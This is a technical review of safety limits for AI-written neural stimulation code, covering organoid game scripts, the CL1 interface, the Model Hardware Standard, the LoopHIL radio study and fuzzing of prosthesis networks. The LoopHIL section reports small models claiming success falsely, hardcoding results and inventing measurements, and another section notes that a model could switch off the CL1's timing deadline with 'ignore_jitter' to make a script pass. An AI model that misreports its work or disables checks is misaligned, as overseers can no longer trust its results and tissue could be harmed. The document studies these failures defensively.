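The total number of pulses also matters. One block of Hill's script lasts at most about 20 seconds and can deliver 200 reward pulses to an electrode. Repeated around the clock, such blocks could deliver about 860,000 pulses a day, not far below the 1.26 million that McCreery and colleagues gave their cats. At 1 nC, each pulse would carry half the charge at which they found minimal loss of neurons. But the loop has no stated daily limit, and the model could propose stronger stimulation next.

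### Repeated release of dopamine

The limit on dopamine has a similar gap. Hill's range limits each flash of light to 100–1000 milliseconds, but neither the prompt nor the file limits the number of flashes or the time between them. With the same parameter file, an organoid that captured its prey a hundred times would receive a hundred times as much light as one that captured it once.

Jordan and colleagues tested a reward of this kind. They added 1 millimolar caged dopamine to the medium and stimulated an organoid in 240 steps over five hours. When the same stimulus evoked more spikes, an 800-millisecond ultraviolet flash released dopamine, for a maximum possible exposure of 192 seconds. Spike counts generally rose, but they point out that a single experiment cannot show that the dopamine was responsible.

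The dose depends on more than the exposure. Each flash uses up some of the caged compound, so later flashes may release less. The medium also circulates in a closed loop, with fresh medium added about once a day, so released dopamine can remain in contact with the organoid after the flash. Dopamine can form a dark pigment, neuromelanin, which the platform's cameras can detect. A validator would therefore need the starting concentration, a running total of the exposure since the last change of medium, and a rule that blocks further flashes above a set dose.

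A range check can also miss a mistake in the length of a flash. FinalSpark's poster *Neuroplatform for research in wetware computing* (2024) prints the code for the dopamine loop with an exposure value of 800, but the comment beside it gives 100 milliseconds. The published methods confirm 800. Both values lie within Hill's range, so a model that learned from this example and followed the comment would produce flashes an eighth of the correct length, and they would still pass the check.

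### How an artefact could steer the game

In the second prompt, Hill asks for a complete Python script and describes four functions, but gives no ranges for their parameters. Hill also leaves out the amplitude and pulse duration of the reward, so the model supplied 5 µA and 200 µs.

The script's most serious fault is that three of the four electrodes that decide the predator's next move can also carry a position signal. The prompt puts the predator's position 2 on electrode 2 and the prey's position 6 on electrode 14. The model extended this pattern, so the predator's eight positions use electrodes 1 to 8 and the prey's would use 9 to 16. The prompt does not specify which electrodes should control movement, and the model assigned 0 and 1 to left and 8 and 9 to right, so electrodes 1, 8 and 9 can have both roles.

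Stimulating through an electrode causes a disturbance in that electrode's recording, called a stimulation artefact. Stoppini and colleagues report electrode impedances below 100 kilohms, measured at 1 kHz. At that upper limit, a current of 1 µA produces roughly 100 millivolts, about a thousand times the height of a large spike in their recordings. Until the signal settles, the software may count the artefact as spikes. FinalSpark warns users to be cautious about apparent spikes within about 10 milliseconds of a pulse.

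In Hill's script, an artefact could trap the predator:

1. The predator starts at position 2 and moves one step left, to position 1.
2. The script signals the new position by stimulating electrode 1.
3. The software counts the artefact as spikes on electrode 1, which adds to the total for left.
4. The total for left exceeds the total for right, so the script orders another move left.
5. Position 1 is the end of the line, so the predator stays there and the same thing happens at the next step.

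The effect on the score could be large. If a coin toss decided every move, the predator would reach the prey within 15 steps in about 38 percent of trials, but this would fall to about 18 percent if position 1 were a perfect trap. When the capture rate is 70 percent or less, the script prints a suggestion to repeat the block "with increased reward saliency", although Hill's prompt had asked only for a suggestion to repeat it. If the next prompt included that advice, an artefact could lead the loop to stimulate the organoid more strongly.

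A different choice of electrodes would raise the score instead. If electrodes 2 to 5 controlled movement to the right, each position signal could push the predator one step closer to the prey, and it would arrive in four steps every time. The organoid would contribute nothing, but a loop that keeps high-scoring protocols would keep this one. The script suggests moving the prey after a successful block, and the prey's signals could then interfere too. With the prey at position 1, its signal would use electrode 9 and push the predator to the right, away from the prey.

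The script sends the position signals, waits 100 milliseconds and calls `get_spike_counts`. Hill does not define the period this function covers, so the prompt leaves unclear whether the count includes the artefact. If the function covers the previous 100 milliseconds, it includes the artefact unless it skips the start. The Neuroplatform offers a count that does skip it, beginning 10 milliseconds after stimulation and continuing for 200. If Hill's function starts counting only when the script calls it, the artefact has passed, but so has most of the organoid's response. Liu and colleagues found that activity after a single pulse usually returned to its earlier level within 60 milliseconds. The predator would then move mostly according to spontaneous activity.

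Skipping 10 milliseconds removes the artefact but keeps any real spikes that the pulse evokes near electrode 1. This bias may be small, since Liu and colleagues found no systematic shift of activity towards the stimulated electrode. Using separate electrodes for signals and movement would avoid the bias, and a validator could enforce the separation by comparing the two lists of electrodes. But somebody has to think of that rule first, because each electrode number is valid by itself and would pass an individual check.

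A control experiment can catch such problems without a specific rule. Liu and colleagues used organoids to classify Braille letters, converting touch-sensor data into patterns of stimulation. A classifier identified 83 percent of the letters from the combined responses of three organoids. The same kind of classifier reached 82 percent when given the stimulation settings directly, so nearly all of the accuracy was available without the organoids. Classification from the organoids' responses did hold up better when noise was added to the data. A similar control for Hill's game would replace the organoid's spikes with random ones and measure how often the predator still catches its prey.

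### Other faults in the script

The electrode numbers may belong to different organoids. Jordan and colleagues mention electrodes 112 and 119 as two of the eight under one organoid, which suggests that the numbers run in groups of eight. In that case, electrodes 0 and 1 lie under one organoid, 8 to 15 under another, and 16 and 17 under a third. Activity in the first organoid would move the predator left, and activity in the second would move it right. The reward, on electrodes 10 to 17, would not reach the first. FinalSpark's *Stimulation parameter scan* lists a second type of array with 32 electrodes, where the result could be different. A range check would accept the numbers in either case, because the platform's electrodes are numbered from 0 to 127.

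As printed, the script also uses Python's `random` module without importing it. A syntax check would not find this mistake, because the code is grammatically correct. The script would run until the first trial in which the predator failed to catch the prey, then stop with an error when it tried to choose electrodes for the punishment.

A crash like this can affect the next experiment. Parameters uploaded to the Neuroplatform stay enabled until a program disables them, and FinalSpark warns that leftover ones can cause unexpected stimulation. Its sample code for version 2 closes the connection even after an error, but an error would skip the command that disables the parameters. Code that a model copied from this example would have the same weakness. The command to disable the parameters belongs in the part of the program that always runs.

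Another ambiguity is in the punishment call, where the model sets the frequency to 0 Hz for 1 millisecond. The model adds a comment that this means a single pulse, but the prompt does not define 0 Hz. Software that calculates the number of pulses as frequency times duration would deliver none, and software that divides by the frequency to find the time between pulses would crash.

The script would also need software to connect it to the real platform, because Hill's functions do not match the interface in FinalSpark's guide. In version 2, each electrode can hold only one set of parameters, and a new set overwrites the old one. Hill's script needs several sets for electrode 14, which carries the prey's position, the reward and sometimes the punishment. Each change must be uploaded, and FinalSpark's examples wait ten seconds after an upload, but the script allows 100 milliseconds between steps.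 If the connecting software loaded all the settings at the start to save time, the reward settings could overwrite those for the prey's position, and the organoid would no longer receive the prey's signal.

### What a validator for scripts would have to do

A parameter file is fairly simple to check because each number sits in a named field. A script is harder to check because it can calculate its numbers while it runs. Hill's pseudocode for the avoidance task, for example, makes the punishment stronger the further the organoid moves into the forbidden zone. Such a script may contain no amplitude that a validator could compare with 20 µA. A dry run would show the values from one simulated game, but an organoid that behaved differently could produce others.

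Limits inside the stimulation functions would apply at the moment of delivery, however the script produced its values. Hill's `fire_pulse_train` could refuse any call above 20 µA or 4 nC per phase, count the pulses on each electrode and enforce a pause between trains. It could not check whether the chosen electrodes made sense for the game.

This protection works only if the script has no other route to the equipment. Hill's model writes ordinary Python, which can import any library installed on the computer. If the platform's own library is installed there, a generated script could upload parameters directly to the controller and bypass every limit in `fire_pulse_train`.

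## Interfaces that carry their own limits: the Cortical Labs CL1 and the Model Hardware Standard

A laboratory that writes limits into its own stimulation functions still has to stop generated scripts from calling the manufacturer's library directly. The problem is smaller if the manufacturer builds the limits into that library. The Australian company Cortical Labs has done this for the CL1, a commercial device that keeps living neurons on a grid of 64 electrodes and lets Python programs stimulate them and record their spikes. *CL API* (Hogan, Doherty and colleagues, 2026) describes the device's programming interface. The Model Hardware Standard, which Anthropic announced in August 2026, applies a similar idea to laboratory and factory equipment in general.

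### How a CL1 script describes stimulation

A CL1 script does not switch the current on and off. It creates objects that describe the stimulation and submits them to the library. This script requests 40 pulses at 50 Hz on two electrodes, each with 200 µs at −2 µA followed by 200 µs at +2 µA:

```python
import cl

with cl.open() as neurons:
    electrodes = cl.ChannelSet(12, 13)
    pulse = cl.StimDesign(200, -2.0, 200, 2.0)
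    train = cl.BurstDesign(40, 50)
    neurons.stim(electrodes, pulse, train)
```

Hogan and colleagues call this approach declarative because the programmer states what should happen and leaves the scheduling to the system. If both electrodes are free, the first pulse starts 80 to 120 µs after the call.

On the CL1, a script submits the whole pulse at once, so a crash in the script cannot leave the first phase running. That dangerous fault could occur if the script had to turn the current on, wait and then reverse it. A later command can interrupt a train only between pulses, so it cannot cut off the second phase and leave the charge from the first.

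### The documented limits

Cortical Labs lists limits for these objects in its reference documentation. The table compares them with Hill's proposal for organoids.

| Setting | CL1 | Hill's parameter prompt |
|--|--|--|
| Current | up to 3.0 µA in either direction | 0.1 to 20 µA |
| Phase duration | multiples of 20 µs | 50 to 500 µs |
| Charge | up to 3.0 nC in total | no limit; the ranges allow 10 nC per phase |
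| Frequency of a burst | up to 200 Hz | no limit |
| Charge balance | no rule listed | a suggestion |
| Total number of pulses | no limit listed | no limit |

The CL1's limits exclude every reward and punishment pulse in Hill's examples, because the weakest uses 5 µA. These limits suit the CL1 but may not suit another device. On the Neuroplatform, for example, Liu and colleagues found that pulses below 4 µA rarely evoked spikes.

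The charge limit restricts current and pulse duration together, which Hill's ranges do not, but "total charge" could mean three things. If it means the sum of the phases, a balanced 3 µA pulse can last 500 µs per phase. If it applies to each phase separately, the pulse can last 1000 µs per phase. If it means net charge, the limit does not restrict the pulse's duration, because a balanced pulse has zero net charge.

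A programmer could probably find out which charge the limit applies to without stimulating anything. `StimDesign(600, -3.0, 600, 3.0)` describes a pulse with 1.8 nC in each phase, which makes a sum of 3.6 nC and a net charge of zero. If the library rejects this pulse, the limit applies to the sum. Otherwise, a second pulse with phases of 1200 µs would show whether the limit applies to each phase or to the net charge.

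Narrow limits also catch mistakes in the values a model enters. `StimDesign` takes plain numbers in a fixed order, so a model could easily swap duration and current. A phase of 160 µs at 1 µA would become 1 µs at 160 µA, which breaks two limits. A current entered in nanoamps (1000 instead of 1) or a duration entered in milliseconds (0.16 instead of 160) would also fail.

The CL1 handles frequency differently, rounding it to the nearest value it can deliver. It works in steps of 20 µs, so the interval between pulses can be off by up to 10 µs. At 200 Hz, where the interval is 5000 µs, the error is at most 0.2 percent, and this maximum is smaller at lower frequencies.

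### Pulses that leave charge behind

None of the listed limits requires a balanced pulse. `StimDesign` accepts one, two or three phases, and the reference includes an example with a single phase of −1 µA for 160 µs. This pulse delivers 0.16 nC of charge, and no later phase cancels it. Cortical Labs recommends starting with a negative phase for charge balance, but the order of the phases does not determine whether they cancel.

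The company's example three-phase pulse has three equal phases, like the pulse in Hill's parameter file, and leaves a net charge of 0.16 nC. A model that learned from the documentation could copy this pulse.

A sign error has a larger effect. If a model wrote `StimDesign(160, -1.0, 160, -1.0)`, the call would stay within every listed limit, but each pulse would deliver 0.32 nC in one direction. At 40 Hz, that is an average direct current of 12.8 nanoamps, unless the electronics discharge the electrode between pulses. A laboratory can add the missing check with a few lines of code that multiply each phase's current by its duration, add the signed results and reject any pulse whose sum is not zero.

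### All-or-nothing admission

Each electrode on the CL1 has its own command queue of limited size. If a script requests a reward on eight electrodes and one queue is full, a simpler system might stimulate the other seven, and the neurons would receive a pattern that nobody had designed. The CL1 treats the request as a single transaction, which it admits or rejects as a whole. If it rejects the transaction, it removes any part already queued and raises a `TransactionRejected` error.

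This rule keeps the pattern intact but does not test whether the pattern is safe. It rejects a train only when the queue lacks space for it, so a harmful train that fits gets in.

The protection also depends on how the script groups its commands. Each direct call to `stim` is a separate transaction, so if a script makes eight calls for eight electrodes, some can succeed while others are rejected. To submit them together, the programmer has to collect them in a `StimPlan` object and run that. The script must also respond properly to a rejection, because if it catches the error and carries on, it may record a reward that the neurons never received.

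If a script fails, the CL1 may still deliver pulses it has already accepted. In one example, Hogan and colleagues change the stimulation frequency four times a second by interrupting a burst of 1000 pulses and starting another. The last line of the script interrupts the final burst, so an error before that line would leave the burst in the queue. At 4 Hz, the lowest frequency in the example, 1000 pulses last more than four minutes. Unless closing the connection cancels them, the interrupt command belongs in the part of the program that runs even after an error, like the command that disables leftover parameters on the Neuroplatform.

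### A user's own check for reserved channels

Users can add checks for rules that the library doesn't cover. In one open-source project, neurons on a CL1 play the video game Doom through software that converts the state of the game into stimulation and the neurons' spikes into moves. According to the project's documentation, the hardware reserves five of the 64 channels (0, 4, 7, 56 and 63) for purposes such as calibration and diagnostics. When the program starts, it stops with an error if its settings include any of these channels.

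The Cortical Labs reference does not list any reserved channels, and it gives a shorthand for selecting every channel except two, which would include all five reserved channels. The Doom project's check would not catch a generated script that selected them in a later command, because it examines only the settings at the start.

The project's list of settings, *PPOConfig*, also addresses two faults that could affect Hill's game. First, it uses separate electrodes for signalling the state of the game, controlling moves and delivering rewards. Second, it has a test mode that replaces the spikes with random values or zeros, to show whether the neurons contribute. The page advises against a more complex decoder, which could learn to play the game without relying on the neurons.

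A value can still leave its permitted range after the program starts. In the default settings, negative feedback at the end of an episode has a frequency of 120 Hz, and another setting lets the program scale feedback by up to a factor of two when an outcome is surprising. If the program doubled this frequency, it would request 240 Hz, which the CL1 does not allow. Each number looks acceptable in the settings file, and only a check at the moment of stimulation would find the problem.

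Other mistakes would also pass at that point. The default settings are 500 pulses per burst and 160 µs per phase, but elsewhere the project's documentation gives one pulse and 120 µs. A model could follow either version without breaking a limit.

### Deadlines that a script can switch off

Many CL1 experiments run a loop that reads the latest spikes, selects a response and stimulates. The loop can run up to 25,000 times a second, or once every 40 µs. At that speed, the script's own code has about 33 µs for each pass. If the code takes longer, the library raises a `TimeoutError` and the loop stops.

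The deadline matters because connections between neurons can strengthen or weaken depending on differences of a few milliseconds in when the neurons fire. A script that kept falling further behind would deliver each response too late, and the experimenter might mistake the effect for a failure of the neurons to learn.

The argument `ignore_jitter=True` turns the deadline off. Cortical Labs does not generally recommend it, but the error message lists it as an option, after advice to make the code faster. This is a weakness when a language model writes the script, because a model that has to make the script run can respond to the error by adding the argument, and the next run will finish normally. A laboratory can guard against this by searching generated scripts for `ignore_jitter` and for `jitter_tolerance_frames`, which relaxes the deadline.

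The company prefers another method, `recover_from_jitter`, for scripts that have to pause, for example to contact a remote server. This method skips the passes the script missed and resumes once the loop has caught up. The script's normal code does not run during the skipped passes, so it cannot interrupt a train that is already queued.

### When the neurons set the stimulation rate

One example by Hogan and colleagues sends a pulse to the same electrode after every spike. The loop runs 25,000 times a second for one second, and each pulse has two phases of 1 µA and 160 µs. In the printed output, the pulses follow the spikes by 160 to 200 µs.

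The script fixes the current and duration of each pulse, but the number of pulses depends on how often the neurons fire. In another example, the device recorded 97 spikes in one second, which would trigger about 97 pulses across the array under this script. A culture that fired in synchronised bursts could receive many more. Stimulation can also evoke new spikes, each of which triggers another pulse. If the software counted a stimulation artefact as a spike, the loop could continue without any neural activity, although the few lines of printed output show no sign of this.

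The 200 Hz limit may not prevent such a runaway. Cortical Labs specifies it for `BurstDesign`, but this script sends single pulses. For the `stim` function, the reference lists only lead-time constraints. A 320 µs pulse plus the minimum 80 µs lead time takes 400 µs, which would allow up to 2,500 pulses a second on one electrode. A user would have to test whether the device permits that rate.

A minimum gap between pulses would be a simple remedy. If the script blocked stimulation of an electrode within 100 milliseconds of its last pulse, that electrode could receive at most ten pulses a second, however active the neurons were. Long experiments would still need a daily maximum. At 200 Hz, an electrode would take an hour and 45 minutes to receive 1.26 million pulses, the daily number in McCreery and colleagues' experiments on cats.

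The CL1's recordings can be used to count pulses but not to add up charge. According to the reference, the table of stimulation events records the channel and time of each event, but not the current or duration. A laboratory that wants a running total of charge would have to log those values itself, using a separate data stream that the library provides.

### What the simulator leaves out

Cortical Labs provides a simulator that accepts the same commands as the device, so a user can try a script without neurons. Hogan and colleagues note that the simulator may not enforce all of the hardware's capacity limits, so it can accept a transaction that the CL1 would reject. They advise users to test such cases on the device.

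The simulator also does not enforce deadlines. According to Cortical Labs, it displays a warning where the CL1 would raise a `TimeoutError`. A slow script can therefore finish in simulation but stop on its first run with living neurons.

The most important difference for the script that sends a pulse after every spike is that the simulated neurons do not respond to stimulation. The simulator generates random spikes by default and can also replay a recording. Either way, pulses cannot trigger more spikes, so the runaway cannot occur in a dry run.

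Users can replace this data with a model that does respond. Cortical Labs provides sample code for a data source that produces one spike on the same electrode after every pulse, which is biologically unrealistic but useful for testing. With the spike-answering script, a single pulse should start a chain of spikes and pulses that continues until the loop ends, which would show the tester that nothing in the script limits it.

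### Who writes and enforces the limits in the Model Hardware Standard

The company that designed the CL1 also set its limits. The Model Hardware Standard (MHS) must work with equipment from many manufacturers, so somebody must supply the limits for each device. Anthropic first developed the standard with the Janelia Research Campus, a biology institute in the United States, and opened a research preview to selected laboratories and manufacturers. Forlini (2026) reports in *Anthropic makes first move into physical AI with universal standard* that the MHS works with any AI model, but that only a handful of companies had access at first.

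Anthropic describes the following steps:

1. A driver connects the device to the computer and offers simple commands to read a value, such as a temperature, or write one.
2. The user adds tags in ordinary language with information that the code does not contain, such as the weight of a robot arm.
3. The driver turns this information into a reference file, which lists what the device can measure, what an agent can adjust and which safety limits apply.
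4. An AI agent reads the file and operates the device through the Model Context Protocol (a common way to connect models to tools), a command line or a program.

The user can write the tags directly or answer questions from an agent, which then writes them. A manufacturer can also specify limits. TNW's *Anthropic tests a new standard for Claude* gives the example of a vendor that restricts the speed and angles of a heavy robot arm. A stimulator would need limits from both the manufacturer, which knows the maximum current of the electronics, and the laboratory, which knows the size of its electrodes and the condition of its cells.

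An agent that interviews the user to set limits can record them incorrectly. If it writes 20 milliamps where the user meant 20 microamps, every later check will compare commands with the wrong limit. Someone should therefore compare the generated file with the equipment's manual before the first run.

Anthropic writes that the reference file covers the limits that "will be enforced", but does not explain in its announcement which component enforces them or how a sentence in a tag becomes a numerical test. If the driver refuses commands outside the limits, it protects all three ways of controlling the device, but if the limits only inform the agent, they work only when the agent reads and obeys them. Agents can also save a series of commands as a program that runs without further reasoning, and such a program would contain only the limits that the agent included.

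Separate write commands would also make joint limits harder to enforce. Suppose a stimulator has a ceiling of 4 nC per phase, and an agent wants to change from 2 µA for 1000 µs to 20 µA for 100 µs. Both pulses carry 2 nC. But if the agent writes the new current first, the device is briefly set to 20 µA for 1000 µs, or 20 nC. A driver that checks the product after every write would reject the change, even though the final pulse is within the limit. If the driver checked each value separately instead, a trigger between the two writes could deliver the 20 nC pulse. The CL1 avoids the problem because a script submits the current and duration together. An MHS driver for a stimulator would need a single command for the complete pulse.

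Anthropic plans to release the standard as open source, along with findings from the preview on how to deploy it safely. It seems not to have done so as of early December 2026. Until it does, outsiders cannot examine how the drivers handle limits.

### What the early users report

Anthropic's announcement includes results that several partners reported themselves. Most concern speed or convenience. For example, researchers at Carnegie Mellon University reported measuring the effects of different doses about three times faster than before.

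The result from QuEra, which builds quantum computers, is more about reliability. Its lasers must hold a very precise frequency, and an agent developed a controller that restores this "lock" without human help 99.3 percent of the time when a laser loses it. The announcement does not include the number of attempts or details of the failures. The task also suits automation because an instrument can measure whether the laser has the right frequency, while a neural stimulation experiment often has no such test of success.

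Researchers at the biotechnology company Genentech tried MHS on a standard test for the amount of protein in a sample. Some samples foamed and caused errors, and the researchers had to guide Claude, Anthropic's model, to trace the errors to the liquid rather than a software bug. A limit on commands would not have helped, because a sample could foam even when each command was valid. Stimulators can fail in a similar way. In Plexon's example, a pulse is cut short at the voltage limit, and an agent would not find that fault in the script.

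Anthropic also observed Claude learning to align a laser by making an adjustment, looking at the beam through a camera and trying again. Claude then wrote a script that performed the alignment with a single command. This trial and error is less suitable for living tissue, where every trial adds to the dose. The planned application closest to neural stimulation is a driver for ScanImage, a program that controls laser-scanning microscopes in hundreds of neuroscience laboratories.

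### European machinery rules

The European Union's new Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027 and, according to TNW, covers AI-based safety functions for the first time. Manufacturers of products in some high-risk categories will no longer be able to self-declare compliance. TNW argues that an MHS file that limits a robot arm's speed and angles performs a safety function, so its author may have written a regulated component.

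It is less clear how far this applies to laboratories. TNW discusses a robot arm and mentions no rule or exemption for laboratory equipment. The directive that the regulation replaces exempts machinery specially designed for research and for temporary use in laboratories, but that does not obviously cover a commercial robot in permanent use. An electrical stimulator has no moving parts and may not count as machinery. A laboratory would have to check the regulation's definitions for each piece of equipment.

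### LoopHIL: limits in code on a radio bench

Anthropic's announcement does not compare agents with and without MHS. *LoopHIL* (Shah, Sara and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar comparison for wireless equipment. Its system gives a language model a fixed set of tools for operating radios, programming a small transmitter called a tag, and reading measuring instruments. The model can also analyse saved data in Python, but that code runs in a sandbox without access to the network, USB or serial ports, so the model can reach the equipment only through the tools.

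LoopHIL checks a task at several stages:

1. The model turns the request into a JSON specification. Software checks it against a schema and the limits of the equipment, then locks it so that the model cannot lower the target later.
2. Before a command reaches a device, software calculates values such as transmission power, frequency and the share of time spent transmitting. It refuses a command that exceeds a limit and returns an error to the model.
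3. A series of tests takes its own measurements and stops at the first failure, naming the device that probably caused it.
4. The model may report success only after all the tests pass.

Shah and colleagues gave four tasks to six models, three from Anthropic and three from OpenAI. Each model tried each task once with LoopHIL and once with an ordinary coding agent that had direct access to the equipment. A separate check then compared the reported results with evidence from the hardware.

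| | Ordinary coding agent | LoopHIL |
|--|--|--|
| Transmit a plain radio signal | 4 of 6 | 5 of 6 |
| Send data between two radios | 5 of 6 | 5 of 6 |
| Send data from a tag that reflects a radio signal | 3 of 6 | 4 of 6 |
| Send data from such a tag to a commercial receiver | 1 of 6 | 5 of 6 |
| All tasks | 13 of 24 (54%) | 19 of 24 (79%) |
| False reports of success | 7 | 4 |

With only one run in each case, some of the difference could be luck. LoopHIL succeeded in six cases where the ordinary agent failed, and the reverse never happened. If the two were equally good and the cases independent, a result this one-sided would occur about 3 percent of the time. The comparison also cannot show what the limits contributed to the success rate, because LoopHIL added tools, expert notes, tests and limits together.

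The effect on transmission power is easier to attribute. In the first task, ordinary agents transmitted at up to about 19 decibels above the level the prompt specified, or nearly 80 times the power. With LoopHIL, every run used the specified power because the software enforced it. An equivalent error in a stimulator's current could destroy an electrode.

LoopHIL calculates some of its limits from the parameters that the model's firmware declares, so those limits would be wrong if the firmware declared one value and used another. This weakness would matter for stimulation too. The CL1 avoids it by checking the actual pulse that a script submits. A laboratory could also measure the current independently, for example with a resistor in series with the electrode.

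The tag's signal can also pass every LoopHIL test and still fail in use, because the radio that checks it accepts larger timing errors than the commercial receiver does. Shah and colleagues therefore graded the tasks separately.

All the false reports came from the two smallest models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.6 Luna. With the ordinary agent, they failed seven of their eight runs and claimed success in all seven. With LoopHIL, they failed five and claimed success in four of those. Some of the false results were fixed values written into the code, some were physically impossible, and others were "measurements" generated by software. The larger models also failed four runs with the ordinary agent but did not report success. A laboratory that uses a small model to save money cannot rely on the model's account of whether a protocol ran correctly.

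When Shah and colleagues also asked the models to reduce the tag's power consumption, the problem extended beyond claims about the radio link. With LoopHIL, only one of six models completed the hardest task with this added goal, down from five. The extra work used up time, and changes that saved power could disrupt the tag's timing. Five of the six runs that measured power reduced it, by 19 to 96 percent. In three other runs, the models reported power figures they had never measured, and in another, a model reported a reduction although power had risen.

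## Stress-testing neural networks that set stimulation for visual prostheses

The limits in the CL1 and LoopHIL apply to each command as it arrives. A laboratory can also test a model in advance by giving it thousands of inputs and searching its outputs for dangerous stimulation. Downing and colleagues did this for visual prostheses, which stimulate the retina or the visual cortex so that a blind person sees spots of light. The neural networks they tested turn a camera image into settings for each electrode. The method also applies to language models because it checks only the output, and a charge limit applies to a pulse whatever produced it.

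Researchers have also begun to use neural networks to design stimulation for patients. UC Santa Barbara's *AI Brings Bionic Eye Research into Focus* (2026) describes an experiment with a 27-year-old blind man who had 96 electrodes temporarily implanted in his visual cortex. Downing and colleagues worked entirely in simulation.

### Four limits on a stimulation pattern

These networks assign each electrode a train of balanced biphasic pulses with an amplitude *a* (in µA), a phase duration *p* (in milliseconds) and a frequency *f* (in hertz). Downing and colleagues write each limit as a quantity V, and a pattern breaks the limit if V is greater than zero.

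| Limit | V | Retinal maximum | Cortical maximum |
|--|--|--|--|
| The pulse must fit its period | 2p − 1000/f | depends on f | depends on f |
| Charge per electrode | p × a − maximum | 628 nC | 20.4 nC |
| Total current | sum of all a − maximum | 6 mA | 3.6 mA |
| Active electrodes | number with a > 0 − maximum | 100 of 225 | 30 of 60 |

At 300 Hz, for example, the period is 3.33 milliseconds. Two phases of 2 milliseconds take 4 milliseconds, so V is 0.67 and the pulse is physically impossible. A retinal pulse of 400 µA with phases of 2 milliseconds carries 800 nC per phase, which is 172 nC over the limit. If 40 cortical electrodes each deliver 100 µA, the total is 4 mA, which is 0.4 mA over the limit. That pattern also exceeds the limit on active electrodes by ten.

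The total current can be too high even if every electrode is within its own limits. Suppose 90 retinal electrodes each deliver 80 µA at 20 Hz, with phases of 1 millisecond. Each pulse takes up 2 milliseconds of a 50-millisecond period and carries 80 nC, about an eighth of the maximum. The number of electrodes is also acceptable. But the total current is 7.2 mA, above the maximum of 6 mA. A program that checks one electrode at a time would pass all 90, and JSON Schema has no keyword for adding their currents.

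The total applies only if all the electrodes pulse at once. A stimulator that staggered the pulses could deliver this pattern without reaching 6 mA, so the check may reject some patterns that the equipment could deliver safely.

The formulas assume positive amplitudes, but a CL1 script writes the first phase of a typical pulse as a negative current, such as −2 µA. A check that used this value directly would calculate a negative charge and count no active electrodes, so it would pass patterns of any strength. A check that copies the formulas should therefore use the absolute value of the current.

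The formula for the second limit, which Downing and colleagues call a charge-density limit, doesn't include electrode area because the manufacturer or researcher has already allowed for it in the maximum charge. That maximum therefore has to suit the electrode. Downing and colleagues take their cortical limits from published human studies and describe them as conservative, but their 20.4 nC limit is about two and a half times the 8 nC per phase at which McCreery and colleagues found neuron loss in cats. None of the four limits restricts the number of pulses over time.

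### How coverage-guided fuzzing works

Fuzzing is a software-testing method in which a program (the fuzzer) alters inputs at random to provoke failures. In coverage-guided fuzzing, the program also records which kinds of behaviour it has already produced and concentrates on inputs that lead to new ones. Downing and colleagues' version works as follows:

1. The tester supplies a set of starting images, called seeds.
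2. The fuzzer picks a seed, giving preference to those it has used less often.
3. It alters the image at random, for example by rotating, blurring or brightening it.
4. The network converts the altered image into stimulation settings.
5. Software calculates V for each limit and records a violation if any value is above zero.
6. If the result widens coverage, the altered image joins the seeds, so the fuzzer can alter it again later.

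The fuzzer makes ten altered images from one seed before it picks another, and it stops after a set number of tests.

Coverage is a number between 0 and 1. The two measures that performed best both divide a range of values into equal intervals, or bins, and calculate the share of bins that contain at least one result.

The first measure, VO-KMVP, uses the ratio of each quantity to its limit. For example, a cortical pulse of 10.2 nC has a ratio of 0.5. Each electrode has its own bins for pulse length and charge, and the whole pattern has bins for total current and the number of active electrodes. With ten bins per quantity, the retinal network would have 4,520 bins. An altered image that raises the charge on one electrode from 1.0 to 1.2 times the limit may fill a new bin and become a seed, so the search can progress to more severe violations.

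The second measure, VO-KMOC, bins the settings themselves, which for the retinal network are an amplitude, duration and frequency for each of 225 electrodes. It does not use the limits, so an image that produces an unusual but safe setting still becomes a seed. Altering that image further may lead to a violation elsewhere on the array.

A fuzzer that doesn't measure variety can find the same fault over and over. One of the simpler strategies took the image with the most violations and made many slight variations on it. This produced far more violations than any other strategy, but also the least diverse ones. If a laboratory compared two models by the raw number of violations, it could be measuring how easily each one repeats a single mistake.

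### How much coverage helps

Downing and colleagues compared their six new coverage measures with five older ones, which track activity inside the network, and with four strategies that use no coverage. Every strategy ran for the same amount of time, so measures that were slow to calculate allowed fewer tests. They ran each strategy six times, three with seeds from the network's training data and three with seeds from ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. The score gives equal weight to the number of violations and their diversity.

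They also repeated the scoring, lowering one limit at a time by 10 percent, because some patients may need lower limits. The ranking stayed the same. The table shows the range of scores from these repeats.

| Strategy | Retinal networks | Cortical networks |
|--|--|--|
| VO-KMVP (ratio to the limit) | 0.93 to 0.98 | 0.92 to 0.94 |
| VO-KMOC (range of settings) | 0.81 to 0.83 | 0.93 to 1.01 |
| Best strategy without coverage | 0.49 to 0.50 | 0.90 to 0.93 |
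| Best measure of activity inside the network | 0.32 | 0.40 to 0.41 |

Coverage made a large difference for the retinal networks, but keeping every altered image as a seed worked almost as well for the cortical ones. The cortical networks choose only amplitudes, with frequency and duration fixed, so there is less to explore. A laboratory whose parameter file has only a few fields might therefore get most of the benefit from a simple random search.

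Measures based on internal activity performed poorly, and the better measures need only the output. This is useful to laboratories that rely on commercial language models, because they cannot see inside those models.

Testing on unaltered images missed an entire type of violation. None of the 10,000 images in the retinal network's test set produced a physically impossible pulse, but the fuzzer found such pulses. By the usual statistical standards, finding none in 10,000 images is still compatible with a true rate of up to about 3 in 10,000. At 30 images a second, that could mean an impossible pulse roughly every two minutes.

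The fuzzer's results prove that a violation can happen but don't show how often violations would happen in use, because the fuzzer deliberately searches for unusual images.

### Violations and the effect of safety penalties

Downing and colleagues then used VO-KMVP to compare six retinal and three cortical networks. The original retinal network produced more than 500,000 violations of the pulse-length and charge limits. In the other networks, the types of violation depended partly on what the network could control. The cortical networks used a fixed pulse frequency and duration, so they could not produce an impossible pulse. They broke the charge limit more often than the retinal networks and the total-current limit less often. Only the cortical networks activated too many electrodes.

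Five of the retinal networks shared a design but differed in how their developers had tried to limit the stimulation they set. Some were trained with a penalty for long pulses or high frequencies. The image error in the table measures how much the simulated user's view differed from the original image.

| Restraint | Image error | Violations compared with no restraint |
|--|--|--|
| None | 0.0625 | |
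| Penalty on pulse duration | 0.0703 | fewer of charge, more of total current |
| Penalty on frequency | 0.0537 | fewer overall |
| Both penalties | 0.0592 | fewer impossible pulses, more of charge |
| Fixed cut-off for frequency | 0.0628 | largest drop in impossible pulses |

All three penalties reduced the total number of violations, but two of them made one type more common. A network that has to shorten its pulses can compensate with more current, which may explain why the duration penalty increased the total. The frequency penalty improved both safety and image quality, so the two do not always conflict. *End-to-end learning of safe stimulation parameters for cortical neuroprosthetic vision* (2025) also reports that keeping stimulation within safe limits during training did not make the simulated images worse.

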